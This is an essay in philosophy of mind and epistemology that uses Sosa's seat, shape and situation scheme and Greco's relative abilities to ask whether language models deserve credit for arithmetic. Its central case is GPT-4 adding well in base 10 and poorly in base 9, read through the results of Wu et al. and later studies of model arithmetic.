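# Condition-relative competence and language model failures on counterfactual task variants

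## Competence, conditions and credit in Sosa's epistemology

A language model can add two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but get most of its sums wrong in base 9. Does it deserve credit for the base-10 answers?

The question belongs to virtue epistemology, a branch of the philosophical study of knowledge. Virtue epistemologists explain what is good about a belief by what is good about the believer, such as keen eyesight, a sound memory or skill at arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, the movement began with Ernest Sosa's papers of the early 1980s. Sosa has since worked out in some detail how an ability can depend on conditions, so his account is a natural one to apply to a system that succeeds in one number base and fails in another. Applying it requires the large concession that a model can have beliefs, or something close to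 them, but the question about credit does not arise without that concession.

### Aptness and credit

Sosa's standard example is an archer. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests her competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose one gust pushes a well-aimed arrow off course and another happens to push it back. She shot well, but she hit the target because of the wind. In *The Virtue Epistemologists*, Sosa told Marshall (2016) that he calls an attempt apt, by stipulation, exactly when its success manifests the relevant competence. A success manifests a competence when it comes about through the exercise of that competence and not by luck.

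Beliefs fit the same pattern. A belief aims at truth, so an accurate belief is a true one, an adroit belief comes from intellectual competence, and an apt belief is true because of that competence. Sosa identifies knowledge, at its basic level, with apt belief. Linda Zagzebski, another virtue epistemologist, popularized a case that parallels the windblown arrow. Mary glances into the living room, sees a familiar figure in her husband's chair and believes that her husband is in the room. The man in the chair is his brother, but her husband is also in the room, dozing in another chair where she cannot see him. Her belief is true and her eyesight is fine, but her eyesight does not explain why the belief is true, so she does not know that her husband is in the room.

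Sosa's account does not require a conscious aim. It allows functional aims, such as a perceptual system's aim of representing its surroundings accurately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the heartbeat as an example of a performance the account covers. In *Mind-World Relations* (2015), Sosa also extends aptness to perception and intentional action. So even if a model lacks intentions, that would not exclude its answers from the account.

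An apt success earns credit. In *The Cake Theory of Credit*, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio explain that virtue epistemologists use "credit" to mean that the success is attributable to the performer as her own. Credit in this sense is separate from moral praise. In Sosa's example of a perfect murder, the killer can claim credit for the excellence of the shot even though the act is an abomination.

On Sosa's account, a shot can be apt even if it could easily have missed, which bears directly on altered tasks. Suppose someone nearly drugged the archer before the competition, or a gale that would have ruined the shot passed just to the north. Sosa still counts the shot as apt, because her competence was in place when she shot and the hit manifested it. He says the same about knowledge. On his view, a success in the conditions that held is still apt even if the person would have failed in conditions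 that nearly held.

### Seat, shape and situation

In his 2007 book *A Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa defined a competence as a disposition with a basis in the agent that would make her highly likely to succeed when she tries in appropriately normal conditions. The definition depends heavily on what counts as normal conditions, and Sosa later divided these conditions into separate parts.

Sosa uses the example of a driver to distinguish the seat, shape and situation of a competence, a scheme J. Adam Carter sets out in a review of Sosa's textbook *Epistemology* (2017) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The seat is the lasting basis of the skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps even when asleep or drunk. Her shape is her temporary state, such as whether she is awake, sober and alert. Her situation is her external conditions, such as the road surface and the light.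 The seat alone gives her what Sosa calls the innermost competence. Seat and shape together give her an inner competence, and adding a suitable situation makes the competence complete. A good driver who is asleep has only the innermost competence. If she is awake, sober and alert but on sheet ice, she has the inner competence but not the complete one.

Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio express this kind of disposition as a conditional. If X had the seat Se while in an appropriate shape Sh and an appropriate situation Si, and something triggered the disposition, X would produce the result. They treat shapes as intrinsic to X and situations as extrinsic, a distinction that causes problems when X is software.

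The scheme also applies to answering questions. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, lists the same components for a person who is deciding whether to answer: her skill with that kind of question, her current shape (awake, alert, sober), and her situation, including whether the light is adequate and how far away the object is.

The question "can she drive?" therefore has no single answer. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, observes that it can be equally correct to call a driver in bad conditions competent or not competent, depending on whether one means her basic skill or her complete competence. Many claims about whether a model "can add" have the same ambiguity.

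Gómez Alonso also questions whether the situation should count as part of a competence. If it does, a driver loses a competence when the road freezes, though nothing about her has changed. He prefers to say that she keeps the competence and that conditions affect only whether she can exercise it, much as a glass wrapped in styrofoam is still fragile. Similarly, a model that fails at addition in base 9 might have a general ability to add that the unfamiliar base keeps it from showing. It might also have no such ability, and a count of wrong answers alone can't distinguish the two cases.

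He also takes from Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015) the point that the strength of a disposition shows only over a sufficient spread of cases. Two people may be equally likely to lose their temper at a particular insult, while only one of them is irascible, because the other stays calm in nearly all other situations. A test of only base-10 sums covers many inputs but a single number base, which is a narrow spread if the disposition being tested is a disposition to add.

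In 1981, arguing against philosophers who wanted knowledge to rest on infallible foundations, Sosa proposed requiring only a way of forming beliefs that leads to truth given "the subject's normal state and surroundings". *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, an overview of his work, calls this the earliest expression of his later view. He later called the normal state "shape" and the surroundings "situation". He introduced the archer example in the 2005 lectures behind *A Virtue Epistemology*. A 2010 paper addressed which combinations of seat, shape and situation count as competence, and *Judgment and Agency* incorporated the full structure into his theory of knowledge.

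In *Sosa's bi-level virtue epistemology*, Turri recounts two of Sosa's older examples, which show how much he relied on the reference to normal conditions. In the first, extraterrestrials form beliefs in ways that are nothing like ours but work well on their own planet. Their beliefs seem justified, and Sosa can agree, because their dispositions are reliable relative to the environment that is normal for them. In the second, a normal person can tell at a glance that she is seeing a white triangle against a black background, but not that she is seeing a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces. Sosa grants her a competence for recognising triangles but not dodecahedra. It would be odd to conclude from her trouble with dodecahedra that she had only been guessing about triangles.

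### Who fixes the suitable conditions

Nearly every disposition is reliable in some conditions, so something has to settle which conditions count. Sosa holds that a community settles this in advance by caring about performance in certain combinations of shape and situation. Nobody tests a driver by asking how she would do drunk and underwater, because no community values that sort of driving. Likewise, we judge eyesight by how well a sober person sees in good light. Gómez Alonso notes that normal circumstances also set a threshold, so a good driver must cope with ordinary roads but need not cope with hurricanes.

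The selection can rule out dispositions that are perfectly reliable. Drugs put the cyclist Lance Armstrong into a shape in which he tended to win, but Sosa denies that the resulting disposition was a competence. Carter is less sure, and thinks the answer may depend on how a person uses an enhancement and, for beliefs, on whether she has integrated it responsibly with the rest of her thinking. Either way, a high success rate in given conditions is not enough for a competence, so a model's base-10 score alone cannot show whether it has one.

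Carter's deeper complaint is about consistency. Sosa holds that a basketball player shooting under gymnasium lights need not consider whether the power might fail, because that is a background condition and does not concern an athlete as such. Carter replies that what a community happens to value seems equally not to concern a knower as such, yet on Sosa's account it helps determine which dispositions yield knowledge. Carter leaves room for a principled answer from Sosa but does not supply one.

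The dependence on interests has awkward results for arithmetic. People do almost all their adding in base 10, so a community might well choose base 10 as the condition that counts and ignore base 9. But the same people also value addition as a general method that a pupil can apply to a new case once someone explains that case. By that standard, the ability to add only in base 10 is a rather limited competence. Sosa's account does not determine which of these interests should set the conditions.

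Sosa does say that lowered breadth makes for a lesser competence, just as lowered reliability does. In the interview with Marshall, he considers an archer whose policy is to shoot only when the target is a foot away. She would be superbly reliable, but he calls her competence unimpressive, rather than absent. The parallel with a language model is imperfect, because this archer holds back when the target is distant, while a model that receives a base-9 sum usually answers it. Sosa attributes knowing when to hold back to a second-order competence.

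### Greco's relative abilities

John Greco, another leading virtue epistemologist, defines ability as relative to conditions and an environment. In *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), he says that a person S has the ability to achieve a result R in a set of conditions C, relative to an environment E, if and only if S has a high rate of success in achieving R across the relevantly close possible worlds where S is in C and in E. A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone, and the close ones differ little from the actual world. Failures when S is not in both C and E therefore do not count against the ability. C corresponds roughly to Sosa's shape and E to his situation.

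On this definition, the model has the ability to add relative to base 10 and lacks it relative to base 9, which is consistent and seems to resolve the puzzle. But the definition is easily met. A device that looked up each of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in a stored list would also have a perfect success rate across close worlds, and whether such a device can add is what is in dispute. So if Greco's account is to distinguish the adder from the list, it must do so through his condition on credit.

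Greco holds that credit for a success depends on how salient the agent's ability is in a causal explanation of that success. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio place this view in a family they call the Cake Theory. On these views, credit comes in degrees, and the degree depends on how much of the responsibility for the success belongs to the agent's competence rather than to other factors, such as luck, helpers or the weather. The success is creditable outright only if the competence's share is large enough.

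Greco accepts that explanations, and therefore credit, depend on who is asking. The police may blame a car crash on speeding while city planners blame the traffic layout, and both may be right. Explanations also tend to pick out abnormal factors. When a tiger walks into the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building, the tiger explains the panic, even though the panic also required residents who fear tigers. Credit for a model's correct sum would vary in the same way. Someone who has only ever seen the model work in base 10 might cite its skill at addition, while someone who has just watched it fail in base 9 might cite how common the sum is in its training text. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio find such dependence on context hard to accept once one extends it to moral credit. Sosa's notion of manifestation is at least meant to give a verdict that does not depend on who is asking.

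Jennifer Lackey's objection to both accounts, which also bears on language models, is that a person can have knowledge without deserving credit for it. In her example, Morris has just arrived in Chicago and asks the first passer-by for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city extremely well and tells him. Lackey argues that Morris now knows where the tower is, though his own ability hardly explains why he is right and the passer-by's does. Sosa answers that Morris earns partial credit, as a quarterback does for a touchdown pass that more fully manifests the team's competence. Greco answers that it is enough for Morris's own efforts and abilities to be involved in an appropriate way.

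A model's answer to a familiar sum may similarly originate with other people, who worked out the sum and wrote it down in text that became training data. If the model reproduces a result that appeared there many times, those people's arithmetic explains why the answer is correct better than any arithmetic of the model's own. On Sosa's reply, the model might still deserve some credit for retaining the sum and producing it at the right moment, but that would be credit for remembering, whereas the original question was about adding.

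### Counterfactual variants

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave the puzzle its experimental form. They treat a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

that takes an input x to an answer y under a "world model" w, by which they mean the conditions that the task presupposes. For addition, w includes the number base. Let x be the sum 27 + 62. In base 10 the answer is 89, and in base 9 it is 100. The default world, w_default, is the set of conditions behind most instances of the task in the text that models learn from. A counterfactual variant keeps the task f and its general procedure and replaces w_default with some altered w_cf.

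They write the model's own version of the task as

h(f, w, x) = argmax over y′ of P_LM( y′ | prompt_f(f, x), prompt_w(w) ).

Here h is the answer y′ to which the language model assigns the highest probability, given one prompt that describes the task and the input and another that describes the conditions. The experiment compares how well h does under w_default and under w_cf.

The usual test of a language model draws fresh inputs x and leaves w alone. This is risky for models trained on much of the web, because the test questions, or close relatives of them, may be in the training text. A correct answer under conditions that are common in the model's training distribution, the mix of text it learned from, is an in-distribution success and may reflect memory. Altering w shows whether the procedure transfers to changed conditions. These conditions need not be exotic. Base 9 already exists,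 and another variant makes the programming language Python count list positions from one instead of zero, as MATLAB and R already do. Wu and colleagues stress that a variant is counterfactual only relative to what is common.

A model may fail under w_cf because it missed the instruction and kept working in the default world. To guard against this, they add a comprehension check, a much easier task g under the same altered conditions, with an input x′ chosen so that g has different answers in the two worlds. For base 9, they ask which integer comes after a given one. A model that carries to the next place after the digit 8, and only then, has at least understood what base 9 is.

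Two further assumptions are harder to establish. The first is that the two versions are about equally hard, which must hold if a gap in scores is to be read as overfitting to the default. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. The second is that the model solves the variant directly. They note that some variants allow a shortcut, in which the model translates the problem back into default conditions and solves it there. For example, a model asked for an upside-down drawing could write code for the upright one and rotate the result. They forbade this in the drawing prompts but found no good way to forbid the equivalent shortcut in a logic task. Success through the shortcut would make the underlying procedure look more general than it is.

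Wu and colleagues tested four models from 2023, including GPT-4, on eleven tasks. On most variants the models did better than chance but consistently and substantially worse than on the defaults. This held whether or not the researchers used the phrase "Let's think step by step" to elicit chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people have the competence to handle new task conditions but sometimes need enough "execution budget", such as time to reason and revise, to show it. They draw on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance, what she actually produces when she may be tired, distracted or short of memory. They accept that it is debatable whether their own set-up gave the models enough budget. Chomsky's competence is close, though not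 identical, to Sosa's innermost competence, the seat, and a shortage of time or working space resembles poor shape. If such a shortage fully explained the models' failures, those failures would not be evidence that the models lack the seat, just as swerving when sleepy is not evidence that a driver lacks skill.

### Carrying the scheme over to a model

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) apply Zagzebski's virtue definition of knowledge to language models. On their version, a model knows that p when p is true, the model believes p, and the cause of the belief is motivated only by truthfulness. They say that how to test for this is an open question, and suggest that researchers might look inside a model for different mechanisms behind recalling a fact and guessing it. Sosa's account should be easier to apply, since for him a basic competence is a disposition to succeed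 and needs no virtuous motive. It still takes interpretation, because Sosa built it around drivers, archers and people with questions to answer. The last column of the table is one provisional way to extend it to language models.

| | Driver | Person answering a question | Language model (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Brain, nervous system, body | Skill with such questions | Trained weights |
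| Shape | Awake, sober, alert | Awake, sober, alert | Reasoning budget, sampling settings, examples in the prompt |
| Situation | Road surface, light | Light, distance to the object | The task's conditions, the input, the tools available |

The weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they are the obvious candidate for the seat. The reasoning budget is how much text the model may produce before it has to answer, and the sampling settings control how much chance affects its choice of words. Both can vary while the weights do not change, just as a driver's alertness can vary.

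Prompts are harder to classify. If shape is intrinsic and situation extrinsic, worked examples in a prompt seem to belong to the situation, because someone outside the model supplies them. But once the model has processed them, they alter the internal state that produces the answer, and in that respect they are more like shape. Suppose a model adds correctly in base 9 only after reading a dozen worked sums. If the examples belong to its shape, the model had the innermost competence all along but was not in the right shape to use it without them. If they belong to the situation, the model needs an unusually helpful environment, and one may doubt that a community would count that environment as normal. One could also argue that the examples taught the model to add in base 9 on the spot, but that reading does not fit easily into the table, since the weights have not changed.

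Philosophers also disagree about whether a tool can be part of an agent's competence. A calculator might be part of the situation, like good light, in which case a right answer manifests the model's competence at using a calculator. Some philosophers hold instead that an artifact can partly constitute an agent's cognitive dispositions when it is suitably integrated with the agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent work in virtue epistemology along these lines. On this view, the answer may manifest a competence at arithmetic that belongs to the model and the calculator together.

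The table's treatment of base 9 as an unfavourable situation for an adder, like ice for a driver, is open to challenge. One could instead say that adding in base 9 is a different kind of attempt, as flying is different from driving, and then failure at it would hardly count against the competence. Virtue epistemologists call this difficulty the generality problem. Any episode of forming a belief fits indefinitely many descriptions, some broad, such as "addition", and some narrow, such as "addition in base 10", and the reliability of the disposition depends on the description. Zagzebski favours broad descriptions where the evidence allows.

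### Restriction and defeat

On the restriction view, the failures show that the model's competence is narrower than it looked. The model has a competence to add in base 10, but base 9 lies outside its range, the set of conditions and inputs over which the competence yields success. Correct answers within that range still manifest the competence, and the model still deserves credit for them. Much in Sosa supports this reading. A driver keeps her skill even though she is helpless on ice, and a person can be competent to recognise triangles but not dodecahedra. Defenders of the view have to explain where the narrowing stops. A competence for base 10 could shrink to one for sums that are common in the training text, and then to a list of remembered answers, each always correct. At some point in this narrowing, it becomes strange to say that the model is adding.

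On the defeat view, the failures are evidence about how the model produced its earlier successes. Adding means following a procedure that carries whenever a column's sum reaches the base. A system that had this procedure and passed the comprehension check for base 9 should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. The model does far worse, so it probably never had the procedure and produced its base-10 answers some other way. Those answers therefore lose their credit as addition. The failures don't change what happened inside the model when it answered in base 10, but they remove the warrant for calling it competence. Defenders of this view must explain why the other way of producing answers is not itself a more modest competence, and they must be ready to judge people with equally patchy abilities by the same rule.

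Wu and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion than either verdict. They conclude that the models' abilities on these tasks depend "at least in part" on behaviour specific to the default conditions, and add that task-specific reasoning is not necessarily bad when the task is familiar.

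## Addition in base 9

Adding 27 and 62 takes the same steps in base 9 as in base 10. You add the digits in the right-hand column first. If the total reaches the base, you subtract the base, write down what is left and carry one to the next column.

| Column | In base 10 | In base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right: 7 + 2 | Nine is less than ten, so write 9 | Nine reaches the base, so write 0 and carry 1 |
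| Left: 2 + 6 | Eight is less than ten, so write 8 | With the carried 1 the total is nine, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

The base-9 answer stands for eighty-one, because 27 and 62 in that base stand for twenty-five and fifty-six. In general, if b is the base and s is a column's total, including anything carried in, then

digit written = s mod b, and carry = 1 if s ≥ b, otherwise 0,

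where s mod b is the remainder after dividing s by b. Only b differs between the two sums. A pupil who had learned this rule, and not just its results in base 10, would need to change one number. She would lose the use of some facts she knows by heart, though. In base 10, "seven plus five is twelve" gives her both the digit to write and the one to carry. In base 9 she has to take nine from twelve before she can write 3.

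### GPT-4's scores in 2023

Wu and colleagues first posted their experiment in 2023, and the models they tested are now several generations old. They drew 1,000 random two-digit addition problems for each of five bases. Each prompt named the base and asked for the answer, with or without a phrase to elicit chain of thought. For bases other than 10, they excluded problems whose answer would look the same in base 10, such as 21 + 13, which is also 34 in base 9, so a model that added in base 10 instead would have scored zero.

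GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models, and the table gives its accuracy in per cent. The rows for worked examples come from a follow-up test that also used chain of thought.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| With chain of thought | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
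| One worked example | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Sixteen worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

The filter made the base-10 sums slightly easier than the base-9 sums. About a quarter of random two-digit sums need no carrying in base 10, but every base-9 sum in the test needed at least one carry. This explains very little of the gap. With chain of thought, GPT-4 made 18 errors in base 10, and even if all of them were on sums with a carry, it still got about 97.6% of those sums right.

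The other three models did far worse in base 9. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 scored 9.8%, Claude 0.9% and PaLM-2 0.6%, although all three scored at least 82% in base 10. It is doubtful that Claude and PaLM-2 failed because of the addition, since they may not have understood what base 9 was. The comprehension check asked for the next number after each of 200 numbers, half ending in the base's highest digit and half ending in 0. The number after 30 is 31 in any of these bases, so a model that ignored the base would still get half the questions right. Claude scored 47.5% on the base-9 check and PaLM-2 53.5%. GPT-4 scored 90%, so it answered at least 80 of the 100 carrying questions correctly. It could count in base 9 fairly well but still got most of its sums wrong, so the puzzle about credit mainly concerns GPT-4.

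### Common bases and unequal difficulty

GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, most clearly when it answered without chain of thought. Wu and colleagues point to how common the bases are. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Closeness to base 10 can't explain the difference, since 9 and 11 are its nearest neighbours, and simplicity can't either, since base 16 needs six extra digits (usually written A to F).

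A procedure that takes the base as an input should work equally well however often that base appears in text, so the pattern counts against the idea that GPT-4 had one general adder with a setting for the base. Wu and colleagues call the effect "memorization-like", but the scores fit a set of separately practised skills about as well as they fit a store of remembered answers. A programmer who has practised adding in base 16 may do it quickly and stumble in base 11, without having memorised her base-16 sums.

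The results also partly fit the suggestion that some bases are harder. Wu and colleagues give two possible reasons: base 11 has an additional digit to reason with, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10. Neither explains the results well. If longer sums were harder, base 8 should be harder than base 9, but GPT-4 did better in base 8. The extra subtraction that the pupil has to do affects every base except 10, so it might explain part of the drop from base 10 but not the differences among the other bases.

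Longer sums give some evidence that GPT-4 did not rely on memory alone for its base-10 answers. Its base-10 score fell to 87.1% on three-digit sums and 83.4% on four-digit sums, while its base-9 score fell to 32.2% and then 14.6%. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and its training text is unlikely to have included more than a small share of them, so GPT-4 must have been calculating in some way to get five out of six of these base-10 sums right. Two-digit sums are few enough that it could have memorized those and calculated the rest.

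### Sixteen worked examples

In the follow-up, Wu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 got 48.1% of the base-9 sums right with one example, 67.0% with two, 79.7% with four, 85.8% with eight and 88.4% with sixteen. They emphasise the remaining gap and the diminishing gains, but the recovery is at least as important in deciding how much competence to credit to GPT-4. Its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% with no change to its weights, so the weights must already have held much of what base-9 addition requires.

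Either GPT-4 already had the full ability to add in base 9 and the examples only put it in a suitable state to use it, or the examples taught it a new procedure that lasted for the conversation.

Sixteen two-digit sums contain only 32 columns, but base 9 has 81 possible pairs of digits, so the examples can't have given GPT-4 a complete table of answers. It must already have been able to add single digits and work through columns, which favours the shape reading.

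The speed of the recovery varied with the base, however. In base 8, a single example raised the score from 60.2% to 97.3%. One example is hardly enough to teach base-8 addition, and GPT-4 had scored 82.3% when it answered directly, so the seat of the competence, the underlying skill, was very probably already in place. In base 9 the score rose gradually, which looks more like learning. In base 11 the first example lowered the score from 56.5% to 25.7%, and in base 16 from 74.0% to 49.1%, before further examples made up the loss. A worked example therefore does not seem to act much like sleep, which restores a tired person's ability to use a skill they already have.

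Chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4 in base 9 but lowered its score in base 8 by 22 points. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for drops of this kind. A model told to think step by step may treat an easy task as a hard one, or it may have memorised answers that it cannot derive. If the second explanation is right, some of GPT-4's correct answers in base 8 were memorised, and its ability to add there was less general than its improvement after one example suggests.

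### Off-by-one addition

Scores alone can't show how examples affect a model's internal computation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) examined this computation in smaller models with public weights. Their main task was off-by-one addition, in which the prompt shows 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5 and then asks for 3 + 3. All six models tested learned to add the extra one to some extent, and the two best, Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4, were nearly perfect after eight examples.

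To find the mechanism in one of the six models, Gemma-2 (9B), researchers ran it on ordinary sums and on off-by-one sums. They then copied parts of its internal activity from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run to see which parts changed the answer from 7 back to 6. These parts were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads registered the mismatch in each example between the model's predicted answer and the answer in the prompt, such as 2 and 3. Others carried different pieces of the instruction to add one over to the new sum. For example, one head made the next number up more likely, and another made the ordinary answer less likely.

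When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six of these carrying heads with their output from the ordinary run, Gemma-2's accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and it gave the ordinary sum every time. Its ordinary addition had stayed intact, and the examples had only added a correction to it.

They found the same heads at work in base 8, where the correction is harder because it applies only to some sums. With 32 examples in the prompt they tried 100 sums of each of three kinds:

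- For sums like 60 + 16 = 76, where the base-10 answer is also correct in base 8, Gemma-2 rightly left the answer alone 93 times.
- For sums like 13 + 35, where both digits of the base-10 answer have to change (from 48 to 50), it changed both only 16 times.
- For sums like 25 + 16, where only the last digit has to change (from 41 to 43), it made the right change only 14 times.

In most of its failures, Gemma-2 gave the base-10 answer. It seems to have added in base 10 and then tried to correct the result, usually without success. An unfiltered test would have hidden much of this because it would have included many sums that need no correction. Ye and colleagues warn that accuracy can disguise a flawed procedure.

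Gemma-2's weights held a base-10 adder and a general way to pick up a regular change to an answer, and the prompt supplied the particular change, so neither reading of the examples is quite right for this model. This could be called teaching, though the model already had most of what it needed. Whoever wrote the examples also deserves some of the credit for a correct base-8 answer, just as the passer-by deserves some of the credit for Morris's knowledge of Chicago. GPT-4 may have worked differently, since it was a much stronger model and wrote out its steps, whereas Gemma-2 produced its answers directly.

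A model's way of representing numbers may also suit one base better than another. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model trained on six-digit addition in base 10 learned to represent the remainders of numbers after division by 2, 5 and 10, while one trained in base 15 represented the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. Adding in base 9 requires the remainder after division by 9, which the base-10 features don't supply. Those models were trained only on addition problems, so the result is only suggestive for a model trained on the whole web, but it shows one way the base could be built into the mechanism that does the addition rather than being a parameter the mechanism takes.

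### Newer models in unusual bases

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence for the shape reading. It tested small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on base-7 sums, using Wu and colleagues' prompt. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. By default, these models mostly worked straight through a sum without checking. When Nguyen and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with "Okay", the models tended to go back over their steps, and accuracy rose by up to 60%.

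In one example, the sum is 66 + 50, which is 146 in base 7. Without the forced opening, the model correctly found that the left-hand column leaves 4 and carries 1, but it left the 4 out of its answer, 116. When forced to open with "Okay", it added the columns correctly. It also converted both numbers to base 10, added them, converted the total back to base 7 and got the same answer.

"Okay" contains no information about base 7, so the model can't have learned anything from it. The ability to get the right answer was already in the weights, and the opening word affected whether the model used it. That is close to what Sosa means by shape. But when asked for the capital of Greece, a small model that began with "Okay" reasoned its way to the wrong answer, Thessaloniki. The best shape for one task can evidently be a poor one for another, so "in good shape" has to mean in good shape for a particular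 competence.

The conversion to base 10 makes it harder to say which competence the model used. Someone who adds in base 7 by converting to base 10 and back can reliably get base-7 answers, but she does all her adding in base 10.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models problems in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. The base-7 addition prompt stated the carrying rule, so models could not have failed because they didn't know it. Each model attempted each problem 32 times. In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems, though a limit on the length of the reasoning may have cut some attempts short.

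The smallest of the eight models, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 8% of three-digit sums in base 7 right on the first attempt and 98% right at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt at every sum had an independent 8% chance of success, the model would solve about 93% of the sums at least once, which is close to the observed result. Sosa's definition of competence requires a high likelihood of success in suitable conditions. If the test conditions were suitable, this model lacked the competence, even though it could solve nearly all of the sums when given 32 attempts.

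Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original base-9 test on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest result for stronger models is in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), where GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a test of non-decimal bases. Both models were already old by 2026, so the best models probably no longer fail in base 9. Their success is no reason to credit GPT-4 with the same competence, because GPT-4 had different weights and so a different seat of competence.

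### The edges of base 10

Models also make mistakes in base 10 when the numbers are long. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) at Google asked models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made noticeable errors by 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it still failed when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

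Bie and colleagues traced most of the errors to two causes. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places. They counted an error as misalignment only if at least the first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002% of the time. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column sums to 9 or fails to carry when it sums to 10. Together, these accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

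The close carry errors are more revealing for base 9 because they cluster at the carrying threshold, the only thing that changes between the two bases. A model that carries when a column adds up to 9 in base 10 is mistakenly following the base-9 rule. So these models were not fully reliable at applying the threshold even in base 10, the default condition.

These errors also looked largely independent of one another. If a model has a probability p of slipping at each close carry, its chance of getting through n of them is

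(1 − p)ⁿ.

In random sums, about a fifth of the columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 20-digit sum has about four such columns and a 100-digit sum about nineteen. A model that got one in a hundred of these columns wrong would get all four right about 96% of the time and all nineteen right about 83% of the time. It would be following the same procedure in both cases but would have more chances to make a mistake in the longer sum, as would a clerk adding up a long column of figures.

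Bie and colleagues found that misalignment often rose and fell regularly with the length of the numbers. This is probably because models read numbers in chunks called tokens, which may hold several digits, and the way the digits divide into tokens changes with length. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places. As a result, some models did better on certain longer sums than on certain shorter ones. Competence can therefore fail at some lengths within a model's range as well as beyond it, and some of these failures depend on a feature of the input that a person adding the numbers would not notice.

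One could reply that the test put the models in poor shape, since few people could add two 50-digit numbers while writing down only the answer. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that did significantly better. They also argue that an intelligent system should not depend much on the wording of a request when its intent is clear. That is a reasonable demand on a product, but it does not show what the same weights could do if the model had room to write out its steps.

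Most of these models added many pairs of 20-digit numbers correctly, though there are so many such pairs that no model can have seen more than a tiny fraction of them. Their errors were also ones that a faulty procedure for adding would produce. Defenders of the defeat view can still argue that the models lack a general procedure for addition, but not that they have no procedure at all.

### Which competence is it?

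GPT-4 might have had a competence for addition, for base-10 addition, or only for short base-10 addition. Its answer of 89 fits all three descriptions, but its reliability depends on which one we use. With chain of thought and no examples, it averaged 65.5% over the five bases and 89.6% over two-, three- and four-digit sums in base 10. On two-digit sums in base 10, it scored 98.2%.

This is the generality problem again, an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. The standard statement of the problem is Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Someone who recognises a maple tree through a window is using her eyesight, but she is also classifying a tree by its leaves, and the two types of process may not be equally reliable. Conee and Feldman asked for a principled way to pick the relevant type,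 one that gives defensible verdicts and keeps to the spirit of reliabilism, and argued that nobody had found one.

We risk choosing the description after seeing the scores, which would make the restriction view true of any system. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose the description independently of the scores.

James Beebe (2004) proposed a statistical method for choosing the relevant type of process. Among processes that use the same algorithm for the same problem, the relevant type is the broadest one that no further relevant factor divides into more and less reliable parts. "Addition" fails this test for GPT-4 because accuracy depends heavily on the base, and "base-10 addition" fails because accuracy also depends on the length of the numbers. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson (2013) argued that the method either gives no definite answer or keeps dividing until each type contains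 only true beliefs or only false ones, which would mean fitting the description to the results.

Ordinary classification at least exists before the test. Olsson has argued that people largely agree on how to describe the way someone formed a belief, and that their shared description can fix the type. Most people would say that GPT-4 was adding, and nobody would say that it was doing short base-10 addition. But most people never think about number bases, so their use of the word "addition" doesn't settle whether it includes addition in base 9. Sosa's appeal to what a community cares about has the same problem, as the conflict between everyday use and the classroom already showed.

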